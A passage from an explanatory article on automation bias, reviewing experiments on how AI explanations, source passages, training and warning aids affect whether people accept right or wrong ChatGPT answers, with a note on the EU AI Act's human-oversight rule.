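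Palod and colleagues' better evidence of a problem is that people are poor judges of which explanations help them. When participants found the AI's full reasoning helpful, they accepted its answer 86.7% of the time and judged correctly in 55.8% of cases. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time and judged correctly in 66.7% of cases. But participants may have called the reasoning helpful because they already believed the answer, so the study can't show that the feeling of being helped misled anyone.

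An older experiment shows false trust more clearly. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims that other people had written to be deceptive were true. Each participant judged 20 claims with one kind of help. Some saw ten Wikipedia passages, and others saw an explanation that ChatGPT had written from those passages. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

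| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.25 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% | 0.76 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 |

*Accuracy from Si and colleagues. The last column is calculated from their averages and measures how well people's answers separated ChatGPT's right verdicts from its wrong ones.*

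People were less accurate with a wrong explanation from ChatGPT than with no help. Seeing arguments on both sides raised their accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when ChatGPT was right. The two-sided arguments therefore made people agree with ChatGPT less often, but hardly changed how well they could tell its right answers from its wrong ones, as measured by d′.

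Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. In Si and colleagues' study, replacing a one-sided explanation with a two-sided one raised accuracy by 21 points when the AI's verdict was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when the verdict was right, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than 40% of the time. The same calculation with Palod and colleagues' acceptance rates gives 36%. Few people would consult an AI that was wrong so often. If it were wrong 5% of the time, accepting a wrong answer would have to do about 13 times as much harm as rejecting a right one for two-sided explanations to do more good than harm, on Si and colleagues' figures. Some medical advice might meet that condition, but most questions wouldn't.

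The Wikipedia passages improved people's judgment more than any explanation alone, but people took 2.5 minutes per claim with them instead of one. This is the trade-off the effort view describes. People who had both the passages and the explanation took 2.7 minutes, so they seem to have read the passages. Yet they accepted ChatGPT's wrong verdicts more often than people who had only the passages (57% compared with 46%).

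That could mean that a persuasive explanation misleads even people who have the evidence in front of them, as the wording view holds. But the same people also did better when ChatGPT was right, so they may have leaned towards its answer when the passages were inconclusive. That is reasonable with an adviser that is right 78% of the time. With 16 people in each group, the experiment was too small to show which of these happened.

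Blanchard and colleagues' review suggested that links to sources may be a better compromise than explanations. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern, and also found that contradictions within an answer helped. When one participant asked whether Tesla's first car came out before Dropbox was founded, ChatGPT dated the car first to 2008 and later to 2006, which gives an attentive reader a reason to look it up. *Is That Clear?* (2026), on chatbots that ask their users questions, notes a drawback in the 2025 findings: both explanations and sources made people less willing to ask the chatbot anything further. The first view predicts this, since people have no reason to keep looking when an answer seems complete.

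### Doctors trained to question AI

Training is the easiest remedy for employers to introduce. Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in summer 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically.

The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients. They could consult conventional sources and ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, but didn't have to use the AI. Half of the doctors had access to recommendations without errors, while for the other half the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

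Three other doctors, who didn't know which group each answer came from, scored the reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with the faulty set, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the faulty-set group.

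These averages include the three cases in which both groups got sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the doctors with faulty advice were correct in about 62% of the other three cases. That would be a serious drop in accuracy, but they would still usually have reached the right diagnosis despite the bad recommendation.

The trial shows that 20 hours of training doesn't make doctors immune to automation bias. Untrained doctors might have done worse, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. It also had no group without AI, so the difference between the groups may come partly from good advice raising one group's scores, and not only from bad advice lowering the other's.

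The same team then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). Seventy-two trained doctors diagnosed six patients with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests, plus a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. The score was based on ratings by three AI models, each from a different developer.

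Doctors with these aids scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This suggests that trained doctors needed to know where to focus their attention more than they needed to know that AI makes mistakes. That favours the effort view, which requires an estimate of each answer's chance of error. However, the doctors got the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't show which one helped.

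It is also unclear whether the doctors became more selective or only warier, because the reported result combines the faulty and the sound recommendations. For example, if doctors gained 25 points on the faulty cases and lost 10 on the sound ones, the average gain would be 7.5. With an AI that was wrong in one case out of 20, the same changes would make doctors worse overall. The errors may also have been easier for the traffic light to catch than real ones. The researchers had planted them, so other models had no particular reason to share them, whereas real mistakes may come from gaps that several models have in common.

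### After the first session

Most of these experiments were short. Ghosh and colleagues' sessions lasted about an hour. Participants made three choices in Spatharioti and colleagues' study and rated three summaries in Zhang and colleagues' study. None of the three studies can show whether a remedy still works once people are used to it.

Warnings are likely to lose some of their effect. *Who Does What?* mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors, who see so many warnings that they stop responding. This is more likely when errors are rare, because a larger share of the warnings is false. Suppose a program highlights 80% of wrong figures and 10% of right ones. If half of all figures are wrong, as in many experiments, 89% of the marks point to a real mistake. If only 2% are wrong, 14% of the marks do. Someone who followed up every mark would then find nothing wrong six times out of seven, and could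 reasonably begin to ignore the marks.

A more accurate warning has the opposite problem, because people may stop checking anything it doesn't mark. Skitka's students did this when their monitoring aid failed to announce events. So highlighting could reduce commission errors but add omission errors, and an experiment with three choices would be too short to show this.

Forcing functions may wear off for a different reason, since a person can answer the hundredth question about an AI's assumptions as mechanically as they would click "Proceed". The effort view suggests that making checks easier should stay effective for longer, because checking remains worthwhile as long as the AI makes serious mistakes, but that also needs testing over months.

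### The EU's rule on human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or override that output.

The rule doesn't apply yet. High-risk requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending regulation that, according to Cooley, entered into force on 27 July. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those used for recruitment and credit scoring. For AI built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope. An assistant that drafts ordinary emails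 isn't on the list, so the rule won't cover most of the messages people now read and send.

Awareness alone is a weak defence against automation bias. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' study had learned to evaluate AI critically but still showed the bias, and Skitka's training about automation errors reduced only one of the two kinds. The Act places its duty on the design of the system as well as on the person using it, so a provider could go beyond warnings, for instance by marking the doubtful parts of an answer and making the evidence easy to find.
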